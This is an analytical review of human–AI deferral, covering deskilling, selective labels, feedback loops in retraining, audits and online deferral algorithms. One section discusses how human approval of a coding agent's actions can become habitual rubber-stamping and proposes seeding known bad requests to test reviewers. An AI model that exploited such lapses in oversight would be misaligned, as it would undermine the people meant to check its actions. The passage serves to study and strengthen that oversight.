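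The studies also measured skill at different times, the Polish doctors' while they were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors' after they had stopped. For the experienced Norwegians, the average procedure in the last phase came about four months after the average one with AI, so a loss that wore off within weeks would barely show in the results. For this reason, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. That would be only partly reassuring for a hospital with a deferral system, where the AI stays in use and conditions are closer to those in the Polish study.

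The outcome measures could also explain some of the difference. The Norwegian measure excludes growths under 5 mm. If doctors who get used to AI mainly miss tiny adenomas, detection would fall in the Polish figures and hold steady in the Norwegian ones. Budzyń and colleagues found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure after the AI was introduced as before (0.063 and 0.062), which fits this explanation, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that the data can't rule out a large change in either direction.

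The Polish decline may also have had other causes. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison centres that went without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that adjusting for age and sex doesn't capture. Most of the fall came from a few doctors. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which could be chance. Detection also fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest, which would be expected if their earlier results were partly luck.

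Other evidence is inconclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after the AI was introduced, and the doctors who already found the most adenomas improved faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called that result "a reassuring signal", but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. On this evidence, a temporary loss of skill while AI is in regular use seems plausible, but a large, permanent loss after a few months doesn't seem plausible.

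A hospital would struggle to detect such a loss in one doctor. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 of that doctor's procedures from before the AI's introduction and about 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before and 34 after.

### Losing practice when the AI removes cases

In both studies, the AI assisted doctors who still examined every patient. Deferral removes cases from the expert's list, so the results don't apply directly. A doctor assisted by an AI can let it do some of the searching in any examination. A radiologist who receives a deferred scan without the AI's opinion has to do all the searching herself. She keeps practising on those scans, perhaps more than she would with an assistant, but gets no practice on the scans the AI handles.

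In the two-group example, the AI keeps group A and the radiologist reads group B, where she is right 90% of the time. Suppose that, without practice, her accuracy on group A falls from 80% to 70%. The deferral rule is still correct and the system still gets 90% of scans right, so nobody notices. If the AI breaks down and she has to read everything, she is right on 80% of scans instead of 85%. *AI as Teammate* considers deskilling the most visible kind of training failure, because a person who once passed an assessment now does worse on it. Under deferral, her decline is visible only if someone assesses her on cases the AI normally keeps.

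The loss could also spread to group B. Reading a difficult scan may depend on knowing the full range of what normal tissue looks like, and with the AI in use she no longer sees most of the examples. If this lowered her accuracy on group B below the AI's 70%, the rule would be outdated.

The model by Huang and Vishnoi gives a formula for how far skill might fall. If a person always delegates a share p of their tasks, skill settles at

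(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δ · p)

where 1 is perfect skill and Δ is the strength of decay without practice, relative to learning with it. At Δ = 2, a value they use for illustration, skill settles at 0.82 if the AI takes a tenth of the tasks and at 0.33 if it takes half. But the model assumes that the tasks are all comparable. A deferral system takes the easy ones, and an expert may need less practice to stay good at those.

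### Trainees who see fewer easy cases

Delegating to AI is riskier for beginners. In the version of Huang and Vishnoi's model where delegation adapts to performance, even modest early delegation can leave a beginner permanently dependent on the AI.

In Britain, many radiology training schemes expect trainees to report a certain number of plain X-rays each year. *Radiology AI training and assessment* discusses whether enough of these will remain once an AI reports the normal ones, and whether the remainder will give trainees a distorted idea of what is normal. Nash and colleagues note that recognising a normal X-ray with confidence is sometimes harder than spotting disease. They propose giving trainees selected normal cases, or having them re-report X-rays that the AI has reported as normal. Trainees who know how these X-rays were chosen may expect each one to be normal, so a list mixing normal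 and abnormal X-rays would probably test them better. These arguments concern what could happen and are not based on measurements of trainees working under deferral.

More direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in which 139 students with no radiology training learned to spot hip fractures by judging X-rays and being told after each one whether they were right. In under an hour, the more able students matched the accuracy of qualified radiologists. But students learned less when the training set contained extra images of the kinds people found difficult. A deferral system gives people a similar mix of cases, usually with slower feedback. However, an hour of practice on one type of fracture is very different from years of specialist training, and the result doesn't show whether the disadvantage would last.

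Easy access to an AI's answers may also keep people from getting better at their work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, followed its recommendations and stopped improving.

Working with AI can also build skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted procedures after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer examining the bowel, perhaps a habit they picked up from the frequent alerts.

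This result is less certain than 6,000 patients would suggest, because it compares only six doctors, three in each training group. Among the seven less experienced doctors in Norway, detection rates before AI ranged from 22% to 46%. If trainees vary that much, two groups of three could easily differ by five points without AI. The Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on but kept none of that gain afterwards. Under deferral, a trainee might learn even less from the AI, since it shows her nothing about the cases it decides alone.

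### Trading accuracy now for learning later

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems which divide work should track the progress of junior staff and give them tasks at the edge of their ability. This usually means accepting more mistakes in the short term. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this trade-off is worthwhile.

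In their model, an algorithm chooses which information a doctor sees, and the doctor makes the prediction. The true risk is a weighted sum of test results, with weight aᵢ on test i. The doctor gives test i the weight hᵢ, which may be wrong. The results are independent and scaled to have the same spread, so the doctor's expected squared error for one patient is

sum of aᵢ² over the tests left out + sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests shown

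Leaving out a test loses its information, while showing it adds error if the doctor misreads it. If aᵢ is the test's true weight and hᵢ is the weight the doctor gives it, an algorithm that optimizes only for the current patient should show the test only if (aᵢ − hᵢ)² is smaller than aᵢ². But each time the doctor uses a test, hᵢ moves closer to aᵢ, so an algorithm that also optimizes for future patients may show an informative test that the doctor still misreads.

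In Noti and colleagues' example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, greatly overrating the most informative test. For a single patient, the best choice is to hide that test, which gives an error of 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.5² + 0.05² = 0.2525. But if the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, showing all three reduces the error to zero from the next patient on, while hiding the most informative test leaves it at 0.09.

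| Patients so far | Total error, informative test hidden | Total error, all tests shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 0.9025 | 0.2525 |

By the third patient, the benefit of teaching outweighs the initial loss. In general, the algorithm multiplies the error on each later patient by another factor of δ, a number between 0 and 1, so a higher δ gives later patients more weight. δ can also represent the chance that the doctor stays for another patient. In the example, showing the informative test is better if δ is above 0.64, which means an expected stay of about three patients. If the gap between the doctor's weight and the true one shrank by only 10% with each use, δ would have to exceed 0.90, or about ten patients. An algorithm should therefore teach a permanent colleague things it might not teach a doctor covering a single shift.

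The main theorem is that at least one optimal plan shows the doctor the same set of tests throughout, so the algorithm doesn't need to start with familiar tests and introduce harder ones later. Noti and colleagues also prove that the best set becomes more informative as the algorithm gives more weight to future results or the doctor learns faster. If the algorithm gives future results enough weight, it should always choose the most informative tests it can. It has to estimate what the doctor believes, but moderate errors do limited damage. It will still choose correctly between tests of very different value, and a wrong choice between nearly equal tests does little harm.

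A deferral system would choose cases rather than tests, but the trade-off is similar. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of the scans in group A and a trainee is right on 80%, but she would reach 95% after reading 200 of them. Sending her these scans causes 20 extra errors while she learns and then prevents one error in every 20 scans, so she must read 600 in total to make up for the extra errors. If she leaves before then, the hospital will have made more errors than if the AI had read the scans, and her next employer will benefit from her training.

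The theorem about constant plans may not hold for deferral, because skill never fades in its model. If unused skills decay, a hospital might do better with occasional refresher cases than with a fixed division of work. In the model, a doctor's judgments also always approach the truth with practice, whereas a radiologist may get too little feedback for this to happen.

### How supervisors of AI agents change their habits

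Software agents provide data on how people's habits change with experience, even if their skill does not. An agent that writes and runs code can defer to its user by asking for approval before it acts. The user can also change this rule by letting the agent act without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. These users had fewer than 50 sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. They seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent is working.

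This may reflect growing trust, but Anthropic points out that the default settings required approval for every action, so some users may have taken time to switch to the settings they had wanted from the start. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who try the product, and may have relied on it more from the beginning.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. The company gives this as one reason for making a mode with fewer requests the default, and reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

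The 97% figure doesn't show how carefully people were checking. If 3% of the requested actions were harmful, a user who refused exactly those would approve 97%. So would a user who refused 3% at random, but that user would let through nearly all of the harmful actions. A company could tell the two apart by inserting known bad requests into the agent's ordinary work in a safe test environment, much as Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known cancers to the ones a hospital read each day.

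## What the system stops learning once it decides cases alone

A hospital can notice a change in its radiologists only if the change appears in its data. The records used to train a deferral rule contain the scan, the correct answer and the radiologist's answer, for every kind of scan. Once the system is running, its records are far less complete.

A decision can prevent an outcome from being observed. A bank, for example, can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The expert's judgment is also missing on every case the AI decides alone, and when she does judge a case, the AI may have influenced her answer. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

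### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues study this problem in bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. The labels are selective because the judge's decisions determine which cases have one.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's records, but in the courtroom, half of them have a relative who promises to bring them back. The judge releases those 50, and five fail to return. The judge detains the other 50, of whom 25 would have failed to return if released. The recorded failure rate covers only the released defendants and is 10%, so an AI trained on the records would treat all 100 as low risk. If it released them all, 30 would fail to return. The better the judge is at using information that the records lack, the more the records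 understate the risk.

Medical researchers have long known about a similar problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive examination. The missing outcomes can also be impossible to recover. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered.

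Such data are a particular problem for a deferral rule, because the rule depends on an estimate of how often the expert is right. Leitão and colleagues note that a shop discovers that a purchase is fraudulent only if it accepts it. Suppose a fraud analyst reviews 100 purchases, approves 60 and declines 40, and three of the approved ones prove fraudulent. If 30 of the declined purchases were fraudulent, she was right on 87 of the 100. If only ten were, she was right on 67. If an AI is right on 80% of such purchases, the rule should send them to her in the first case and to the AI in the second, but the shop's records are the same in both.

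### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues compare an AI with a strict judge using a method called contraction, which relies on outcomes from a lenient judge's cases. The lenient judge may release defendants whom the strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's records include outcomes that are missing from the strict judge's.

Suppose each judge sees 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to return. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 112 fail to return. To test an AI, the researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all recorded, and removes the 200 that the AI rates as riskiest. If 90 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the AI did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

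The comparison relies on random assignment, since otherwise the lenient judge might have had easier cases. It also can't test an AI that would release more than 90% of defendants, because no judge in the data did. And it assumes the AI would have detained the same 100 people as the lenient judge. If the AI would have released 20 of them in place of 20 others, it could have had as many as 110 failures, which would almost erase its advantage.

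Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out what such data can reveal. They treat the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. The judges must differ in how readily they release people, and their assignment must be unrelated to any hidden facts about the defendants. Under one further assumption, the share of all defendants who would fail to return if released has an exact formula. With two judges, it is

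(lenient judge's failures − strict judge's failures) / (lenient judge's releases − strict judge's releases)

In the example, that is (180 − 112) / (900 − 700), or 34%. This is impossible, because the share would be only 28% even if all 100 people whom the lenient judge detained would have failed to return. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the extra people a lenient judge releases are no riskier than the average defendant, when a competent strict judge detains those people because they are riskier.

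Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, so they also derive the range of answers that the data allow without it. In this example, the share would be 18% if none of the lenient judge's 100 detainees would have failed to return, and 28% if all of them would have. They then train classifiers to do as well as possible in the worst case within the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range when the decision-maker may have used unrecorded information.

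Deferral can remove the variation that these methods need. Data from several radiologists with different thresholds reveal more than data from just one. If a single AI then decides all the scans in group A, it applies the same threshold to every scan, and no radiologist who is more cautious reads them and finds what the AI misses. A rule that sends each case to the most suitable expert also ends random assignment, so specialists' records are no longer comparable because they see different cases.

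### Treating agreement among experts as the answer

Comparing judges doesn't help with cases that every judge decides the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard statistical corrections fail on such cases because they need every kind of case to have some chance of producing an outcome. They propose accepting the experts' decision where the experts agree.

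The method first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal a case's outcome, the method uses the experts' decision as the label. It weights the remaining cases with known outcomes by the inverse of their predicted chance of having a known outcome. A released defendant who had a 20% chance of release counts five times, representing that defendant and four similar people who stayed in detention.

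De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only an investigation can show whether a child needs to leave home. Filling in labels made little difference on the real data, because the workers rarely agreed almost unanimously to dismiss a report. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed many reports consistently and correctly. A model trained only on known outcomes did badly on these reports, but this showed only when the test set included them. A deployed system could have the same weakness and still pass tests on its own labelled cases.

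Agreement is hard to measure when only one expert sees each case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), a later study of the hotline, estimates how much each worker's past decisions influence the model's prediction of what workers would do. The paper infers that workers agree if the model is confident and many workers' decisions support its prediction, but not if the prediction depends on one or two people. The method allows for the possibility that someone on the night shift may get very different calls from her colleagues.

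All of this assumes that experts who agree are right. They may instead share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't show which is true. For example, if doctors all believe that a certain kind of cardiac-arrest patient never recovers, they withdraw life support, the patients die, and the records appear to confirm the belief.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of handling missing labels and finds that the choice among them changes an AI's predictions more than the type of model does. A hospital or court that spends far more time choosing a model than deciding how to fill in missing labels probably has its priorities wrong.

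### How an underrated expert stays underrated

When the AI decides a case alone, the system has no record of what the expert would have decided, even if the correct answer arrives later. As a result, a deferral system can misjudge an expert and never detect the error. In the two-group example, the AI is right on 90% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose a new radiologist is right on 80% of both.

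1. The hospital tests her on ten scans from group B, and she has bad luck and gets only six right.
2. The system estimates her accuracy on group B at 60%, which is below the AI's 70%, and stops deferring those scans to her.
3. She judges no more scans from group B, so the estimate stays at 60%.
4. The hospital retrains the rule on its latest data, which contain the same ten answers, and gets the same rule.

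A radiologist this good has a 12% chance of scoring six or lower. If she does, the system gets 80% of all scans right instead of 85%, and nothing in its data shows that it could do better.

When the system overestimates an expert, it tends to correct the mistake. Suppose a radiologist is right on only 60% of group B scans but gets eight out of ten right on the test. The system defers group B to her, and each new answer improves its estimate of her accuracy. After 100 scans, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the estimate will probably have fallen below the AI's accuracy. Because the system corrects overestimates but not underestimates, it will gradually come to use its experts too little.

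Frequent updates can make this worse. If the system judged the first radiologist by each successive batch of ten scans from group B and dropped her as soon as one batch fell below the AI's accuracy, it would have a 72% chance of wrongly dropping her within 100 scans.

This problem can also affect an expert whom the system assessed correctly at first. It may be right to send a tired radiologist fewer cases, but Mou and colleagues warn that a system which rarely defers can't detect when she recovers. Her skill may also fade because she no longer practises on group B. In a later test, the AI would then perform better than her, and the hospital might conclude that the rule had been right all along. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this kind of process a self-fulfilling feedback loop. In one of their examples, doctors stop treatment that might have saved a patient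 because a model predicted the patient would die.

Leitão and colleagues explain why the missing judgments are hard to fill in. Mozannar and Sontag's helper model could predict an annotator's answers on unseen images because the images the annotator had labelled resembled the rest. A running deferral system has the expert's answers only on the cases it deferred, which differ by design from the cases it decided alone. A radiologist's 90% accuracy on the difficult scans in group B therefore gives the helper model no sound basis for estimating her accuracy on group A.

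### Why retraining doesn't reveal the error

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they are later judged on. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once it is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). Ordinary retraining fits each new model to the data that appeared under the previous one, without accounting for how the new model will change the data.

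Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem on when repeated retraining settles down. It does so if

ε < γ / β

where ε is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope that training follows. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. A system that moves all the hard scans back and forth at once, as in the earlier example of a radiologist who tires under a heavy load, reacts too abruptly for the theorem to apply.

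Retraining may also settle on a model that is stable but not optimal, as when the hospital ended up deferring half of the hard scans instead of a quarter. The data a stable model produces never contradict it, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. The rule that underrates the radiologist is stable in a similar way, because it fits every judgment she has been able to give.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this framework with missing outcomes. In its model, a bank scores applicants, accepts those above a threshold, sees whether they repay, then updates its scores and repeats the process. The paper calls it naive to train only on the accepted applicants. A hospital does the same if it retrains its rule only on deferred scans, the ones for which it has the radiologist's judgments.

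### The cost of a random audit

The hospital can escape the trap by sending the radiologist a random sample of all cases, including those the AI would normally keep. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and the hospital sends her 2% of them this way, it gets 20 judgments a day and 400 in 20 days. If she is right 90% of the time, the standard error of her measured accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

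or 1.5 percentage points. At the pace of the English mammogram readers, 20 scans would take her roughly 20 minutes a day.

Such an audit would soon reveal the mistake about the radiologist who is right on 80% of group B. About 200 of the 400 scans would come from that group, giving a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with her true lead of 10 points over the AI. The mistake lowers the hospital's accuracy by 5 points, which means 50 more errors a day. After the hospital corrected the rule, auditing ten scans a day from group A would add about one error a day if her answer replaced the AI's. The hospital could avoid that error by recording her answer without letting it replace the AI's, and asking a second radiologist to decide when the two disagree.

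Four hundred judgments are less informative about unusual cases. A type of scan that makes up 1% of the total would appear only about four times, and if 0.7% of the women have cancer, the sample would contain about three cancers. The hospital can audit some cases more often than others, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and no chance is zero. For example, it might audit 20% of the scans the AI finds most doubtful and 1% of the rest, then count each audited doubtful scan five times and each of the other audited scans 100 times. Every kind of case then has a known chance of being judged, which is often not true of past records. Some learning algorithms choose which cases to check and adjust their choices as evidence comes in.

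An audit supplies the expert's missing judgments but not the missing outcomes. If the radiologist and the AI both clear a scan, the woman has no biopsy, and the hospital still has to wait for follow-up to learn whether she had cancer. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, a bank would have to lend to some people it expects to default. A court can't reasonably release dangerous defendants to improve its data, and doctors can't withdraw life support at random. Asking a radiologist for one more opinion is much easier to justify than any of these ways of collecting outcomes.

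The audit should also hide what the AI decided. If the radiologist can tell which scans the AI has already called normal, her answers will partly reflect the AI's opinion. She should get the audit scans mixed in with her ordinary ones, without labels.

### Retraining on decisions made with AI advice

Many organisations have no independent check, such as a biopsy, so they train each version of their AI on what people decided with help from the previous version. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies where this process leads. In the paper's model, a company can measure how closely its AI matches its staff's decisions but not how good those decisions are.

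Let u be the AI's true quality, which the company can't see. With its advice, people reach a quality of

Δ(u) = u + δ

where δ is the improvement that people make on the AI's answers, and may be negative. Sühr and colleagues call Δ the collaborative characteristic function. If the next version learns to copy people's decisions perfectly, its quality will be Δ(u). People then use that version, and the cycle repeats.

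Quality rises while people improve on the AI's answers and falls while they make them worse. It reaches a stable point when people with AI advice do exactly as well as the AI alone. Suppose people with AI advice always reach 17 + 0.8u percent, where u is the percentage the AI reaches alone. If the AI starts at 70%, people reach 73% with its help, so the second version starts at 73%.

| Version of the AI | Company starts with a weak AI | Company starts with a strong AI |
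|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 93% |
| 3 | 75.4% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 83.0% | 86.3% |

Both companies end up at 85%. The second would have done better not to retrain its AI, because every retraining copied the mistakes people made when they overruled it. A different function can have several stable points, and the starting quality determines which one the company reaches. The company can't tell a good stable point from a bad one, because the AI closely matches people's decisions at both. Even rising agreement might only mean that staff accept the AI's suggestions more readily.

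To estimate this function for a real task, Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,408 people online and analysed the answers of 1,289. Each person solved ten knapsack problems, choosing from 18 items to get the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. These problems are hard for people, but a computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the highest possible value. Participants worked either alone or with suggestions from one of six AI models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

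People working alone scored 90.9%. With the weakest AI they scored 89.4%, which was 17.5 points better than the AI's own suggestions. The drop from working alone could be due to chance. With the strongest AI they scored 92.6%, about half a point better than that AI's suggestions, and this difference could also be due to chance. A company that started with the weakest model would therefore get a second version that scored about 89%, and later versions would approach a stable score near 92%.

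The screen showed people the value of both their own solution and the AI's, yet they sometimes submitted the worse one. Always choosing the better one would have raised the stable point. Paying people more for good answers had no detectable effect in the groups that worked without AI.

The true stable point could be higher than 92%, because that was also the quality of the best AI in the experiment. When the researchers instead counted how often people found the best possible solution, people improved on all six models, and no stable point appeared in the range tested. Sühr and colleagues also never ran the full cycle, since they trained all six models on computer-generated optimal solutions rather than on people's answers. The prediction assumes that each new version copies people perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that people can improve on a weak AI at this task, but weaker evidence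 about where years of retraining would lead.

Radiologists and moderators can't compare two solutions by reading totals on a screen, so they may be less able to correct an AI. Sühr and colleagues recommend checking people's decisions with outside experts or patient follow-up, or at least training only on decisions that are probably correct. Hiding the AI's prediction on deferred cases should also weaken the loop. It probably wouldn't remove the loop, because clinicians in the earlier experiment missed more treatments when they saw only that the AI had deferred.

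### When the same experts provide the labels

The problem is worse when the people who decide the deferred cases also define what counts as correct. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, give the example of a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable training data. It asks a few employees to judge the first applicants, trains its system on their judgments, and later defers difficult applicants to the same employees.

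Suppose every employee is always right about one of two groups of applicants and guesses about the other. Three-quarters of the employees guess about group 0, and one-quarter guess about group 1. If the system picks an employee at random for each applicant, it gets 87.5% of group 1 right and 62.5% of group 0. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on these answers does not reduce the 25-point gap. When the system uses one employee's answer as the label, it counts that employee as right, even if the answer was a guess.

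Their remedy is to use outside knowledge about which expert suits which case. A social media platform might start by sending posts in a dialect to moderators who speak it. The system then learns from their answers and gradually identifies other good moderators. In a simulated task with two experts, even weak information of this kind led to 92% accuracy in one run, compared with about 60% without it.

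The gain was smaller in a test on 25,000 tweets with 40 simulated moderators, of whom 30 were better at standard English and ten at African-American English. Knowing two suitable moderators for each dialect raised accuracy to between 82% and 83%, from 79% with a random panel of five. The random panel was less accurate on standard English, even though most of the moderators knew it better, so the test does not clearly show how a majority's bias spreads.

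The remedy also depends on the outside knowledge being mostly right. In the theorem on discovering good experts, more than half of the initial weight for a group must go to people who judge that group accurately. Without this, a closed system could respond to a change of staff by sending fewer posts to a new moderator who seems inaccurate only because she applies the policy better than her colleagues. She would then have fewer chances to influence the labels, and the system would have less evidence that could correct its estimate of her accuracy.

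## Learning the deferral rule while the system is running

A random audit shows how accurate a radiologist is now, but someone still has to decide how many scans to audit and when to change the rule. Online learning automates both decisions. An online system decides a case, observes the result and adjusts its rule before the next case arrives. Because it keeps updating its weights, it can in principle follow a radiologist who improves or declines in ways that no earlier record shows. Mou and colleagues' recurrent rule also responds to an expert's recent answers, but its weights stay fixed after training.

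How much the system learns depends on the feedback it gets. If the AI reports a scan as suspicious and a biopsy finds cancer, the hospital knows that the AI was right, but not what the radiologist would have said. This is called bandit feedback, where the system learns how good its chosen action was but nothing about the actions it did not take. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where pulling one lever doesn't show what the others would have paid. With full information, the system would learn how well every action would have done.

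Hospitals are often in between. The AI can label every scan, including those it defers, so the hospital can score the AI on every scan whose correct answer the hospital learns. The hospital lacks only the radiologist's answers on the scans the AI kept.

### Why the system must sometimes choose the lower-rated action

Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of group B scans and the AI on 70%. If she gets an unlucky six out of ten in testing, the system may permanently send those scans to the AI. To discover such a mistake, it must sometimes choose the reader with the lower estimated accuracy, which is called exploration.

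The system can explore by using optimistic estimates. Ten answers leave a standard error of about 15 percentage points. If the system adds twice that to her measured 60%, its estimate of her accuracy is 91%, so she keeps getting scans and can show that she is better than her test result. The margin shrinks as she answers more. If her true accuracy is only 60%, the optimistic estimate falls just below 70% after about 100 answers, and the deferrals stop. By then the hospital has made about nine more errors than if the AI had read those scans. The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues for queues of deferred cases applies the same idea to the AI, using a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy.

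Another way is to choose at random in a small share of cases. This also gives every action a known chance of selection, which helps the system later correct for the results it did not see.

Exploration causes some errors now to prevent more later. Researchers measure this trade-off by regret, which is the extra loss a learning system incurs compared with the rule in a stated class that proves best in hindsight. If the best rule would have got 850 of 1,000 scans right and the system got 820, its regret is 30. If regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

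### Deferral with a limited budget

Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, applied optimism to a fixed AI and one person with limited time. Their system first chooses at random for a short period. For each later case, it estimates how well the AI and the person would do and how much of the person's time a deferral would use. It defers if

person's expected performance − price · time needed > AI's expected performance

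with optimistic estimates throughout. The price rises when the system is using up the budget too fast and falls when there is time to spare.

Reid and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as √T over T cases if the budget exceeds √d · T^(3/4) (ignoring constants), where d is the number of features that describe a case. For 50,000 cases with 20 features, the required budget is about 15,000 units, and each deferral uses at most one unit. In a simulation with a budget of 8,000 units, regret still grew more slowly than the number of cases, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

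They also replayed the answers of 396 people from Sühr and colleagues' knapsack experiment. The AI was a simple algorithm that scored about as well as the people on average but did well on different problems. Without a budget limit, the system did better than either alone, but its regret grew roughly as T^(2/3), faster than the theorem predicts. Reid and colleagues suggest this is because people's answers vary more on some problems than on others, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Regret was substantially higher when the budget was tight, because the system learns about the person only by deferring. The method can adjust its rule after a shift in the cases, but Reid and colleagues left continuous adaptation to future work.

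### An algorithm for a changing pool of experts

Dang and colleagues let the available experts change from case to case. Their system keeps a set of weights for every label and every expert, and uses them to compute a score from the features of the case. With one radiologist, there are three possible actions: "normal", "suspicious" and "defer". The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. A case arrives, along with a list of the experts who are available.
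2. The system computes a score for each label and each available expert.
3. It usually takes the action with the highest score. With probability γ, it instead picks one of the available actions at random, all with equal chances.
4. It observes whether that action was correct, and the cost of consulting the expert if it deferred.
5. It adjusts the weights.

The exploration rate γ starts at one half and later equals t^(−1/3) for case number t, so it is 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth.

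The system has to correct for how rarely it tries low-scoring actions. Suppose "defer" is not the top-scoring action at the 1,000th case, so the system has a 3.3% chance of selecting it. If the system does defer and the radiologist is right, the algorithm counts this result 30 times to make up for similar cases on which it did not ask her. This makes the adjustments right on average but erratic. More exploration would make them steadier but would mean trying low-scoring actions on more cases. An exploration rate of t^(−1/3) balances these two effects.

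With more than two actions available, a correct answer raises the chosen action's score relative to the others, but a wrong answer leaves the weights unchanged. If the radiologist becomes less accurate, her mistakes therefore don't lower her score directly. The rule shifts to a better action only after the system tries that action through exploration. The adjustments also shrink over time, and the average one is about 100 times smaller at the millionth case than at the 1,000th. If a radiologist's accuracy changes late in the run, the system may send her many unsuitable scans before the rule adapts.

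### What the regret bounds guarantee

Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret over T cases grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), or to √T under a stricter condition. Dividing this bound by T gives an upper bound on the average expected extra loss per case. The table omits constant factors.

| Cases decided | Extra loss per case at T^(2/3) | Extra loss per case at √T |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
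| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A loss of 0.1 means ten extra errors per 100 cases, which is as large as the AI's lead over the radiologist on group A. At the slower rate, the hospital would need a million cases to reduce this to one extra error per 100.

The constants make the guarantee weaker still. In the version that Dang and colleagues published at the AISTATS machine-learning conference in 2026, the bound was proportional to N, the number of labels plus experts. The latest version replaces this with

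B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1

where B limits the size of the weights and ρ, which is at least 1, limits the size of the inputs. With two labels, one radiologist and B = 3, which the paper gives as large enough for three actions, the factor is at least 17. The bound then allows more than one extra error per case after 1,000 cases, so it guarantees nothing at that point. After a million cases it allows 0.17, and getting down to 0.01 would take about 4.6 billion. These are worst-case limits, and a real system may learn much faster.

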